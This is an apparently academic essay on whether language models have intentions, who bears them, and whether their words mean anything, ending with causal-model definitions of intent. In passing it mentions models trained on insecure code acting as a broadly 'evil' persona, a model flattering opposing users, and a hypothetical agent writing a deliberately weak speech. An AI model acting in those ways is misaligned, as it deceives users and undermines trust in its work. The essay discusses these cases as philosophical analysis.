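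### Whether the behaviour is stable enough

Frankish assumes that a chatbot's replies are coherent enough to be explained by some aim. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are less sure. They argue with some confidence that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they say that beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. A system that desires something is disposed to do what would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. A model could represent the world in great detail and still behave too haphazardly to have such dispositions.

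Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the limited range of things a language model can do need not prevent it from having beliefs and desires, since people do a great deal through text and someone who could act only by typing could still have both. They cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and, if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the proposer if it had previously played the one who decides whether to accept. Coding agents, which are language models with access to programming tools, provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and revise plans that fail, and they often write out a list of steps and then follow it.

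Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of separate tendencies instead of a single set of desires. The first two are weak evidence against an intention to complete the current task. An employee's goals often come from a manager, and a person who forgets the whole afternoon by evening may still have intended to fix the sink. The third is more serious because if prompts, training and user instructions favor different actions, and no ordering of goals explains which prevails, the interpreter has no aim from which to predict the system's behavior.

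They think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. The first is that each session might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The second is that the model might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it does not always say what it believes. The second reply risks explaining too much, since a flexible enough interpreter can describe almost any output as an attempt to please. It is stronger if it makes predictions that could fail, such as that the model will agree with each of two users who hold opposite opinions.

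Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive and the competence of coding agents hard to dismiss, but they judge the data inconclusive.

Other philosophers are more confident that language models have mental states such as intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists should count the way models introduce new names for things as evidence of such states. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend attributing a full range of mental states to models in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from what models visibly do instead of testing models against existing theories of the mind. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise their argument, models can answer questions and make suggestions, so they have beliefs and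 desires.

The argument starts from how we ordinarily describe GPT-4, and it depends on that description being right. We say that GPT-4 suggested calling an ambulance, and people who make suggestions usually have a purpose. Frankish denies that models suggest anything, because he thinks they only make moves in a game, so neither side can treat the ordinary description as neutral evidence. Still, common usage favors Cappelen and Dever, and Frankish's main reason for overriding it is his doubtful claim that a system without needs cannot want to communicate.

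### Attitudes without a verdict

Much of this disagreement is about whether the attitudes are real, and David Chalmers offers a way to set that question aside. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he argues that the systems people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behaviour supports interpreting it as believing that it is raining, and the same goes for quasi-desires. Chalmers offers this only as the definition of a new term, whereas an interpretationist would offer it as a theory of belief. He calls the resulting view *quasi-interpretivism*. In the announcement for a lecture in May 2026, he said that language models are "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more than that.

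Someone could extend the definition to intention. GPT-4 would then have quasi-intended an emergency call if its behaviour supported the interpretation that it was aiming at one. People who disagree about Dennett's third premise could still agree about this and use it to predict what GPT-4 would do next. The drawback, which Chalmers acknowledges, is that a system can easily qualify as having quasi-attitudes. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout and quasi-desires to cover the floor.

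Instability may be a problem even for quasi-attitudes. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that a user can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once by telling it to act as a villain. He argues that if one prompt can do this, we are describing a prediction that depends heavily on context, not a psychological state. He prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". But steering toward an outcome is very close to aiming at it, so this vocabulary does not avoid the question of intent.

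Quasi-interpretivism can answer part of the objection. A villain is easy to interpret, often easier than a polite assistant, but no single interpretation fits both. Chalmers accepts this about the trained model and takes it as a reason to attribute the quasi-attitudes to something smaller, which exists within one conversation. If one user gets a villain and another gets an assistant, there are two quasi-agents, and neither is inconsistent. A switch from assistant to villain in the middle of a conversation is harder to account for. Either the quasi-agent has suddenly changed most of its quasi-beliefs, or it kept a quasi-desire to do as the user asks and began to play a part.

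### Which entity has the intent

"GPT-4 meant to get the user to call" could be about several different things. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates:

- The **trained model** is the function that the network's design and weights define. The same model is behind every conversation.
- A **physical instance** is a piece of hardware running the model.
- A **virtual instance** is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines do the computing.
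- A **thread** is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far from the one before, even if the company switches to another model partway through.
- A **persona** is the character that the model produces, such as a helpful assistant.

Chalmers favours threads over models, hardware and virtual instances. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects models because a model is an abstract object that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no one description fits it. He rejects hardware because one step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, while each machine handles several conversations at once. A virtual instance avoids the problems with models and hardware, but it ends if the company switches models partway through a conversation, even though the user may not notice the switch.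 *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays Chalmers's comparison of entities of this sort to an online shopping cart, which is real even though machines around the world maintain it.

Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the paper with Levinstein, reached a similar position with Harvey Lederman in 2025 using interpretationism. Goldstein and Lederman look for an entity whose behaviour can be predicted by attributing a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system too finely. They agree with Chalmers that the trained model fails this test. The suggestion that every session produces a new agent applies the same idea by attributing beliefs and desires separately in each conversation.

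The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything of this kind persists through a conversation. He thinks the steps of a conversation share only a transcript and similar weights, which is too little for a continuing mind, and that the apparent companion is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than the words carries over, because the network stores the results of its processing at each token and retrieves them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Because the links depend on one model's weights, they favour virtual instances over threads. Their reply is not decisive, because another copy of the same model could recompute the same numbers from the transcript.

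An interpretationist can answer Birch without looking inside the network. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that it is at least plausible that the characters in conversations with language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They rely on Dennett's test for real patterns, by which a character has a mind if attributing one to it allows efficient and accurate predictions of the conversation. Since the user and the model sustain the character together, it does not matter how many machines are involved.

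Keeling and Street recognize that this might count too many things as minds. Two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, a game of improvised roles, may create a ruthless queen and a rambling bard. Attributing desires to these characters helps to predict the game, but Keeling and Street do not count them as minds, because the two players' minds alone provide a simpler and more robust explanation. They hold that a chatbot's character is different, and they reject the idea that the model is a mind pretending to be the character. The case for counting the character as a mind depends on rejecting that idea. Frankish's chat game is an obvious competing explanation, since it puts a player behind the character and explains what the character says by the player's one aim.

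Shanahan's later work takes up the same comparison. In 2023 he and his colleagues argued that a chatbot is best understood as role-playing, rather than as having human mental states, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) recounts. On this account the model can play a huge range of characters and takes on whichever one the conversation calls for. The villain in Congdon's example wants to do harm in roughly the sense that Iago does. We can use this desire to predict the character's next line, even though nobody in the theatre has it. Chalmers distinguishes between playing a role and realising it, and thinks a system could realise one.

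A theatre comparison works less well for the default assistant, which appears in almost every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer view that post-training shapes one particular persona and the model mostly works by predicting what that persona would do. They cite experiments in which models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code also behaved like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. These results suggest that a persona can be fairly unified inside a model. Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two further candidates. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes one as the stretch of a conversation during which a persona lasts, and the other as the group of all such stretches of the same persona across a model's conversations. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for both as preliminary.

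Smolin and Wilder measured part of this. They had two models reason about the same case several times, with random variation between runs, and repeatedly asked for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers to a case came from differences between lines of reasoning. An observer could use answers from one line of reasoning to predict answers from another with some success, but usually predicted answers from the same line better. So for beliefs of this kind, some of the pattern belongs to the trained model and some to the particular conversation. The experiment does not show whether the same is true of aims.

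### One model, two speeches

Suppose a town is considering closing its main street to cars. A resident asks a chatbot for a speech in favour of the closure and then, in the same conversation, for a speech against it. Other people in town are asking the same model for one speech or the other.

If the intent belongs to the trained model, the model is aiming both to get the plan adopted and to get it defeated. An interpreter can remove the conflict by attributing only a general aim, such as doing what users ask. That aim is stable, but the interpreter still has to read the conversation to predict which speech the model will write. The model is also an odd agent, because what one resident tells it doesn't affect what it says to another, unless its developer has added a shared memory.

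If the intent belongs to the conversation, the neighbours' requests pose no problem, since each conversation has its own aim. The resident's conversation contains both speeches. It may have aimed first at the plan's adoption and then at its defeat, or it may have aimed throughout at helping the resident. These interpretations make different predictions. An agent that wanted the plan adopted would have a reason to object to the second request or to write a deliberately weak speech, while an agent that wanted to help would write both speeches equally well. If the model writes the second speech as well as the first and without protest, the conversation has one stable intent, to help the resident.

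Persuasion can still be intended as a means of helping. If the resident says the speech has to win over the council, then helping the resident involves persuading the council, and the conversation intends that too. When the resident changes sides, this intention changes, but the aim of helping stays the same.

A drawback of assigning the intent to conversations is that each conversation then has a new agent, which is gone when the conversation ends. "The model intended to help" becomes a loose way of talking about a very large number of brief agents with similar aims. It also becomes impossible to hold the same agent to account after its conversation has ended.

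Attributing intentions to personas would make even the intent to persuade stable, since one character would always want the street closed and another would always want it open. But an interpreter could remove any inconsistency this way, by positing a new character whenever the model contradicts itself. Goldstein and Lederman's rule against dividing the system too finely is meant to prevent this. Keeling and Street's reasoning about the queen and the bard also counts against positing two speakers, since a single assistant writing both speeches explains everything they say. It makes more sense to attribute the intent to that assistant. If the same persona recurs across conversations, it could even be the lasting agent that a thread cannot be, though this depends on preliminary evidence about the model's internals.

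Behaviour alone may not be enough to decide between the remaining candidates. Suppose the company switches to another model between the two speeches and the style and quality stay the same. On Chalmers's view one agent wrote both speeches, while on Beckmann and Butlin's preferred account of virtual instances two agents did. An interpreter with only the speeches could predict them equally well on either view.

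## Whether a model can mean something by what it says

Suppose that a conversation or a persona can aim at things. It might still be unable to mean anything by its words. A paramedic who tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance wants them to call, and she also wants them to understand that she is telling them to. The philosopher Paul Grice built an influential theory of meaning on this second wish in 1957. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends:

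1. the hearer to respond in a certain way, for instance by believing or doing something,
2. the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends this, and
3. the hearer to respond partly because of that recognition.

Philosophers call this a *communicative intention*. It requires more than aiming at an outcome, because the speaker must aim to achieve it by getting the hearer to recognise what the speaker is trying to do. A host who wants her guests to leave can say that it is getting late, or she can quietly turn off the heating. Her aim is the same either way, but turning off the heating works just as well if the guests think the boiler has broken. A chess computer that gives up a bishop to draw out the enemy king does better if its opponent fails to recognise the plan. So a system can have intentions without having communicative ones, and proof that language models lack communicative intentions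 would not show that they have no intentions at all.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that current chatbots meet Grice's standard. Developers train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that scores possible replies by how much people would like them. Because the reward model scores texts, it will not necessarily prefer those that convey a particular fact. It also tracks the average taste of hired raters rather than the current user's state of mind. But these facts about training do not settle what the trained network does.

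Some evidence suggests that models detect what a user is trying to do. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six models, and it could distinguish users who wanted something recognised from those who wanted it evaluated. Someone who shares a finished project, for example, may hope for congratulations rather than criticism. Three of the six models still tended to respond to the surface content of the message. A system could detect a user's intentions without having any of its own, but one that could not detect them at all would be unlikely to satisfy Grice's second and third conditions.

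### The argument that a model's words are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw a surprising conclusion from the lack of suitable intentions. They accept that models produce fluent and useful text, but they argue as follows:

1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Models cannot have intentions of those kinds.
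3. So their outputs are meaningless.

The case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to be talking about the sports equipment. If that is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant. The meaning of many other words depends on the occasion in a similar way. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

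Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves, and the conventions that give them meaning vary. "Boot" refers to footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also refer to a car's luggage space. They think a speaker's intention determines which conventions the speaker is using. They add that intention alone is not enough, since nobody can make a word mean whatever they like.

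The speaker need not think consciously about any of this. Sita has an *implicit* intention to say that a flying mammal is stuck in the window if her thought about a flying mammal explains her words. This condition is much weaker than Grice's, because it leaves out the hearer's recognition. It also makes the second premise harder to defend. To show that a model lacks even implicit intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye must show that nothing inside it explains its words in the way Sita's thought explains hers.

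Software divides text into tokens according to how often strings of characters occur, so tokens often don't match units of meaning. But people read using letters, which don't match units of meaning either. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* makes a similar point, arguing that if a program trained on single letters reliably produced real words, that would be evidence that it was sensitive to words.

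Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model has a single vector, or list of numbers, for both senses of "bat", so nothing in the model could settle which kind of bat it is writing about. But the model uses the same vector for both only at the first step. As Stone and Stojnić explain, it then computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the text around it. Training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" appear nearby. A model that writes about bats as mammals can therefore be in a different internal state from one that writes about bats in a sports shop. The argument from a single vector fails, though this doesn't settle whether such a state counts as a thought about bats.

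Another argument that models cannot mean something by what they say commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The argument is that developers train models only to predict tokens, so any implicit intention a model had would be to predict the next token.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from consistency is stronger. If you ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she could word her answer in many ways, but each would express her belief that the F train goes to West 4th Street. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so its answers to the same question can contradict each other. If a thought explained the model's words, we would expect the content to stay the same when the wording changed.

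They do not discuss interpretationism. An interpretationist would object that the second premise wrongly treats intentions as something to be found inside the model. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, and when the user asks what to do, it recommends thick gloves and a call to a wildlife rescue. The hypothesis that it meant the animal predicts this advice. For an interpretationist, an attribution is true if it keeps making predictions this good.

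The objection about consistency still applies to some ambiguous sentences. Suppose nothing in the conversation suggested either kind of bat, and we restart the model many times from just after it wrote the sentence, asking each time which kind it meant. If it answers "the animal" seven times out of ten and "the sports equipment" three times, neither interpretation predicts its answers well. An interpretationist should then agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that the model had no definite intention when it wrote "bat". In a conversation about flying mammals, though, the answers would hardly vary.

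### How little a word might need

Stone and Stojnić describe the wider dispute as a choice about which of three incompatible claims to reject: chatbots' words have meaning, words have meaning only if the speaker has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever, who think ChatGPT has a full range of mental states, reject the third. Rejecting the second would allow a model's words to have meaning whatever its mental life.

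*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) offers partial support for the view that a model can mean something by what it says. It imagines the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" being traced in the sand by ants by chance, and being texted to a friend by Luke, a student who has read it in a very short article. The ants' pattern has no meaning, whereas Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved the result. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is wrong, but his message is still about Peano because he learned the name from people whose use of it goes back to the man himself. Language models learn from text with the same history.

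On this view, a model can refer to apples without ever having seen or tasted one, though it may still need some kind of intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the requirement that speakers intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then have been talking about Gödel. They find a weaker requirement more plausible, that speakers intend, perhaps only implicitly, to use a word as their community does. Luke meets this requirement, but the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models meet it, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer to things successfully without clearly understanding what a speech community is.

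Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to speak as others do cannot settle which kind of bat a speaker means. They also cite an example from Saul Kripke, whose work inspired much of this approach. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor, so picking up a name from others is not enough to share their use of it. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a model lacks the lighter intention to use words as others do. An interpretationist would probably grant most models this intention, because they use names as people do and rarely give them to new things. A model could have it without aiming to inform anyone, let alone to get someone to call an ambulance.

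Some theories of language do not require even this. Gareth Evans distinguished two groups of people who use a name. Some are acquainted with its bearer and can add to the information their community associates with the name, while others only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is in the second group for Aristotle's name, and a language model might be in that group for every name it uses. Evans also required an intention to take part in the community's practice, so this argument works only if that condition is dropped. Ruth Millikan explains a word's meaning by the function that has kept people using it. That function affects where the word appears in text, and a model learns from those patterns. On her account, if the function is part of why a model outputs the word, the word has its usual meaning there, even with no mental state behind it. The ants' pattern fails this test because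 the function of the words did not influence the ants' path.

Stone and Stojnić use people's mistakes to support a similar conclusion. Someone who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, and the word they produce is still "bat". A doctor might accidentally send a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse tests a patient at four, it would be bizarre to say that the message only seemed to have a meaning. In their view, words get their meaning from their history and the processes that select them, in both people and chatbots.

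These mistakes show that the meaning of someone's words can differ from what they intended. They are weaker evidence about a system that never intends anything, because the doctor did intend to remind somebody of a test. A follower of Grice could compromise by saying that a community needs intentions to establish a convention, but that anything that follows the convention afterwards produces meaningful words.

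### A name for something new

According to the library view, language models pass on what people have written, much as libraries and photocopiers do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald call this view *bibliotechnism*. Before criticising it, they defend it against the objection that models write new sentences, which have no source from which to inherit a meaning. They reply that the individual words carry over from the training text, and that the model combines them in a way that depends on that text being intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

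Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to this defence with an imaginary language, English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training text stayed the same, a model trained on English* would have the same weights and write the same sentences. They infer that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. This test seems too strict, because a photocopier would also copy a page identically in either language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually have meaning.

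Invented names are a harder problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, make up a new name for them and state some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", an 18th-century figure who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, had a role in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, nobody had used the name for him before, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier text. In a second version, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Here, even the parts being named did not exist until the model drew them.

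If models have intentions, we can explain these names the same way we explain names that people invent. On Kripke's theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to Robespierre because GPT-4 intended it to. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationists understand them.

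A defender of the library view can try to find the necessary intention in a person. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and raise a difficulty for each:

| Whose intentions | How they might give the name its reference | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated replies during training | Their feedback ties the model's words to human goals | Models without this training could probably do the task well enough |
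| The model's creators | They meant its words to have meaning, as a thermometer's maker means each reading to stand for a temperature | Another team might create the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The user | The user meant the new name to refer to whoever the text describes | The same prompt could come from a program that picks words at random |
| The reader | Words mean what a reader would take them to mean, or could learn from them | If a frog croaked only before rain, with a sound like "rain", its croak would count as an English word |

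Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to readers the most promising, but the appeal to the user may be better than they allow. In the experiment, a person asked for a new name and wanted it to stand for the figure described, which explains the actual case. The objection depends on our judging that the reply would still refer to Robespierre if the prompt had arisen by chance. It is hard to be confident of that, since they also hold that a sentence produced by drawing words at random is meaningless, however sensible it looks.

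Names that nobody asked for would be better evidence. A model that writes a long program names many functions that its user never thinks about, and it later refers to them by those names, although the rules of the programming language partly explain why it reuses the names.

The defender can also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, while accepting that most of what models write has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply. But a reader who realises that Starlight is Robespierre seems to have understood the text correctly. The defender could answer that the reader has only solved a riddle, by finding the person who fits the description.

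### Make-believe

If a chatbot's words mean nothing, it is puzzling that people learn from them. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the words are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Users treat a chatbot's text as a prop and imagine that someone has said it, just as children playing with a doll imagine that it is a baby.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. As a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, it repeated what patients typed and asked questions such as how that made them feel. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with DOCTOR she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took reactions like hers as a sign of delusion. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had really believed that DOCTOR was an intelligent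 being, she would probably have worried about switching the computer off at night.

People can learn about the real world through make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in a similar way. We "ask" for a sum and accept the "answer", which we can trust because the calculator's outputs are reliably correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also hold that readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker produced the model's text, and then choose the interpretation from which they would learn the most.

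Shanahan compares what the model does to role-play, whereas in Mallory's account the user does all the imagining. Mallory's account fits people who chat with a bot for fun. It fits less well with the user who has chest pain and wants to know what to do, because that user doesn't seem to be imagining anything. Mallory accepts that some users believe they are talking to someone, and claims only that this delusion is not the norm.

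### Which arguments concern intent

GPT-4 could have been trying to get someone to make an emergency call even if its words meant nothing. Its reply is the kind of text that gets people to call, and an agent can use anything that works as a means, as a farmer rattles a bucket to bring in the cows. So the question of intent does not depend on whether Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that outputs are meaningless. Some of their reasons do matter, because if training had left a model with no aim except to predict tokens, it would not be trying to get anyone to call. But their points about tokens and ambiguous words apply only to language, and a chess computer can aim at checkmate without having a concept of a bat.

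Luke's message about Peano, the theories of Evans and Millikan and the doctor's misdirected text all concern what words mean, so someone could accept all of these arguments without knowing whether GPT-4 intended anything. Mallory's proposal assumes that chatbots lack communicative intentions and offers no new reason to think so. But it does weaken Cappelen and Dever's argument from the way people ordinarily describe ChatGPT, because people also say that characters in a play ask questions and make suggestions.

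Only the argument about invented names moves from the meaning of a model's words to the model's intentions, and the intention it supports is an intention to refer to a particular person. According to Stone and Stojnić, the philosophers Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer regard an intention to refer as a kind of communicative intention. If they are right, GPT-4 could not name Robespierre without intending its reader to recognise whom it meant. On a less demanding view, it only had to settle on one person and keep using the name for him. Neither intention would show that GPT-4 wrote its reply about chest pain in order to get the user to call.

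## Defining intent by how outputs would change

The outputs of any working machine depend on its inputs, and most of that dependence has nothing to do with intent. A doorbell rings when someone presses the button, and a language model answers in French when the question is in French. An input-output account of intent has to pick out the kind of dependence that amounts to aiming at an outcome. If it can, we can identify intent without judging which interpretation of a system is best or looking inside the system. Weaker definitions of this dependence are easy to test, but they count accidents and side effects as intended.

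### Tendency, persistence and stopping

What a system intends can differ from what its outputs usually bring about. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Ashton, in which a robotic surgeon operates on a patient with a brain tumour. The patient will certainly die without the operation and will probably die with it. Death is the usual result of such an operation, but the surgeon is aiming for the patient to survive.

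Comparing an action with its alternatives works better. The operation makes survival more likely than doing nothing would, and it doesn't make death more likely. Ashton's definition of direct intent includes a clause that makes a similar comparison. An agent directly intends any result it explicitly aims at, and also any result it foresees that some other available action would have been less likely to cause. Ashton defends the clause by arguing that it reflects what courts do. If someone of sound mind picks up a gun they know is loaded, points it at another person's head and fires, it is reasonable to say that they intended harm.

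But the clause also covers side effects. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance could have stayed at home, which would have made the passengers' deaths less likely. Under this clause, the bomber therefore directly intends their deaths, although Ashton uses the same case to explain why the law needs a separate category of oblique intent. Without the foresight requirement, comparing likelihoods would also make accidents count as intended, because a driver who skids on invisible ice made a crash more likely by setting out.

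Aiming also seems to involve persistence, but reaching an outcome from many starting points isn't enough to make it intended. Dennett's mouse takes a fifth step when someone moves the bar further away, and a good chess program wins from many different positions. But a definition based on persistence alone would again count accidents as intended, because a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. It would also count side effects. A delivery driver who finds one road closed takes another, and she delivers the parcels and burns fuel whichever route she takes. Both outcomes are equally persistent, but she is aiming only to deliver the parcels.

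We can tell whether a delivery driver intends an effect or merely foresees it by asking what she would do if it were certain to happen anyway. If a colleague had already delivered the parcels, she would stay at the depot. If the company were going to use the same amount of fuel whatever she did, she would still set out. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow and would stop if they were sure to grow without her.

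The marble fails this test because it can't switch to another way of rolling, but a thermostat passes because it would stop turning on the heat if something else kept the room warm. The relation therefore separates intended effects from side effects, but some very simple devices still satisfy it.

### Fixing outcomes in a causal model

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) build a formal definition on this idea in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe a situation with variables, such as whether a bomb explodes, and equations for how some variables depend on others. The agent assigns a probability to each *setting*, which is one way that chance factors outside its influence could turn out, and a utility to each complete course of events. They assume that the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, so they can calculate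 what it would have done if some outcome had been *fixed*, meaning certain whatever the agent did.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were certain to die. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

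Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, planting the bomb would still gain Louis 50 from Sibella's death, and the same is true the other way round. Fixing one death at a time gives the absurd result that he intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow several variables to be fixed together. An agent who performs action *a* intends to affect a variable if it belongs to some set O′ for which

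EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*a′*, with O′ fixed as under *a*) among the alternatives *a′*

and no smaller part of O′ has this property. EU stands for expected utility. With both deaths fixed, leaving the bomb at home is worth 100, as much as planting it, so Louis intends both. The requirement that no smaller set will do, called *minimality*, keeps Sibella out of the first version of the story. Fixing both deaths would stop Louis there too, but fixing Rufus's death is enough.

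The alternatives come from a *reference set*, which doesn't have to include everything the agent could have done. Suppose a man can take either of two jobs with the same salary, which is worth 5 to him, while working is worth −1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the salary and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because both jobs pay the same.

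Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies the definition to the bomb on the aircraft. The bomber values the insurance money at 100, a shopping trip instead of planting the bomb at 1, and the passengers' deaths at some negative number *k*. Planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*. We can fix the outcomes one at a time:

- If the payout were certain anyway, going shopping would be worth 101, so the bomber intends the payout.
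- If the explosion were certain anyway, the payout and the deaths would follow from it, and going shopping would be worth 101 + *k*. The bomber therefore intends the explosion as a means.
- If only the deaths were certain, going shopping would be worth 1 + *k*, and the bomber would still plant the bomb. The deaths are a side effect.

These are the right answers for direct intent. But the calculation requires assigning a utility to an insurance payout on a plane that never exploded, and Ashton doubts that it makes sense to assign utilities to impossible situations. This is a problem for a machine whose utilities cover only what can happen, but it is less serious for people, who can say what they would do if an insurer paid out by mistake.

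### From a variable to an outcome

A doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but this doesn't specify which result the doctor intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent who intends to affect a variable intends to bring about a particular value of it if that value has the highest expected utility of all the values possible given the action. The doctor therefore intends a cure, even if the patient dies on the operating table.

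The last condition is demanding. By this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize of $5 million. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that it would be more natural to say the buyer hopes to win, and that such a buyer might be happy with any prize over $10,000.

Ward and colleagues find two faults in the condition, using the example of a system that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. Suppose the best result for the system is that the user falls asleep with the app still running, and nothing it shows affects whether this happens. The system intends to affect viewing, and the best possible value of that variable is viewing by a sleeping user. The condition therefore implies that the system intends this outcome, even though it has no influence over it. It also implies that the system does not intend viewing by a user who is awake, which is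 the reason it chose its videos.

Both faults come from identifying the intended outcome by its value to the agent. An outcome can be the best available even if the agent did nothing to bring it about, and an agent can act in order to bring about an outcome that is good but not the best.

### What would make another action just as good

Ward and colleagues keep the method of fixing outcomes but drop the requirement that an intended outcome be the best. In their simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to have the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be just as good, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed without a fire,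 he would still want to start one for the money, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

This version can fail when an agent has several reasons, as with Louis's two victims. Ward and colleagues describe Alice donating to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She would keep her money if she received only one of these benefits. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter.

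They give no figures, so suppose that donating costs her 10, each benefit is worth 7 and the newsletter is worth nothing. Donating is then worth 3 × 7 − 10 = 11. Alice compares this with keeping her money while some of the benefits come to her anyway:

| Benefits she gets without donating | Value of not donating | Value of donating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 |
| One | 7 | 11 |
| Two | 14 | 11 |
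| All three | 21 | 11 |

No single benefit makes keeping the money as good as donating, so on the simplest version of the definition Alice intends none of them. Ward and colleagues follow Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in counting an outcome as intended if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that are enough together. Here the minimal sets are the pairs of benefits, and each benefit belongs to two pairs, so Alice intends each one. The newsletter belongs to no minimal set, because a sufficient pair doesn't need it and a single benefit is still not enough with it added.

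The simplest version fails in the original case because the two remaining benefits, worth 14, would still justify the cost of 10. It would not fail in every case where one benefit alone is too little to persuade her. If each benefit were worth 4, one would still be too little, and all three, worth 12, would still justify donating. But if one were guaranteed whether or not she donated, she would stop, because the other two would be worth only 8.

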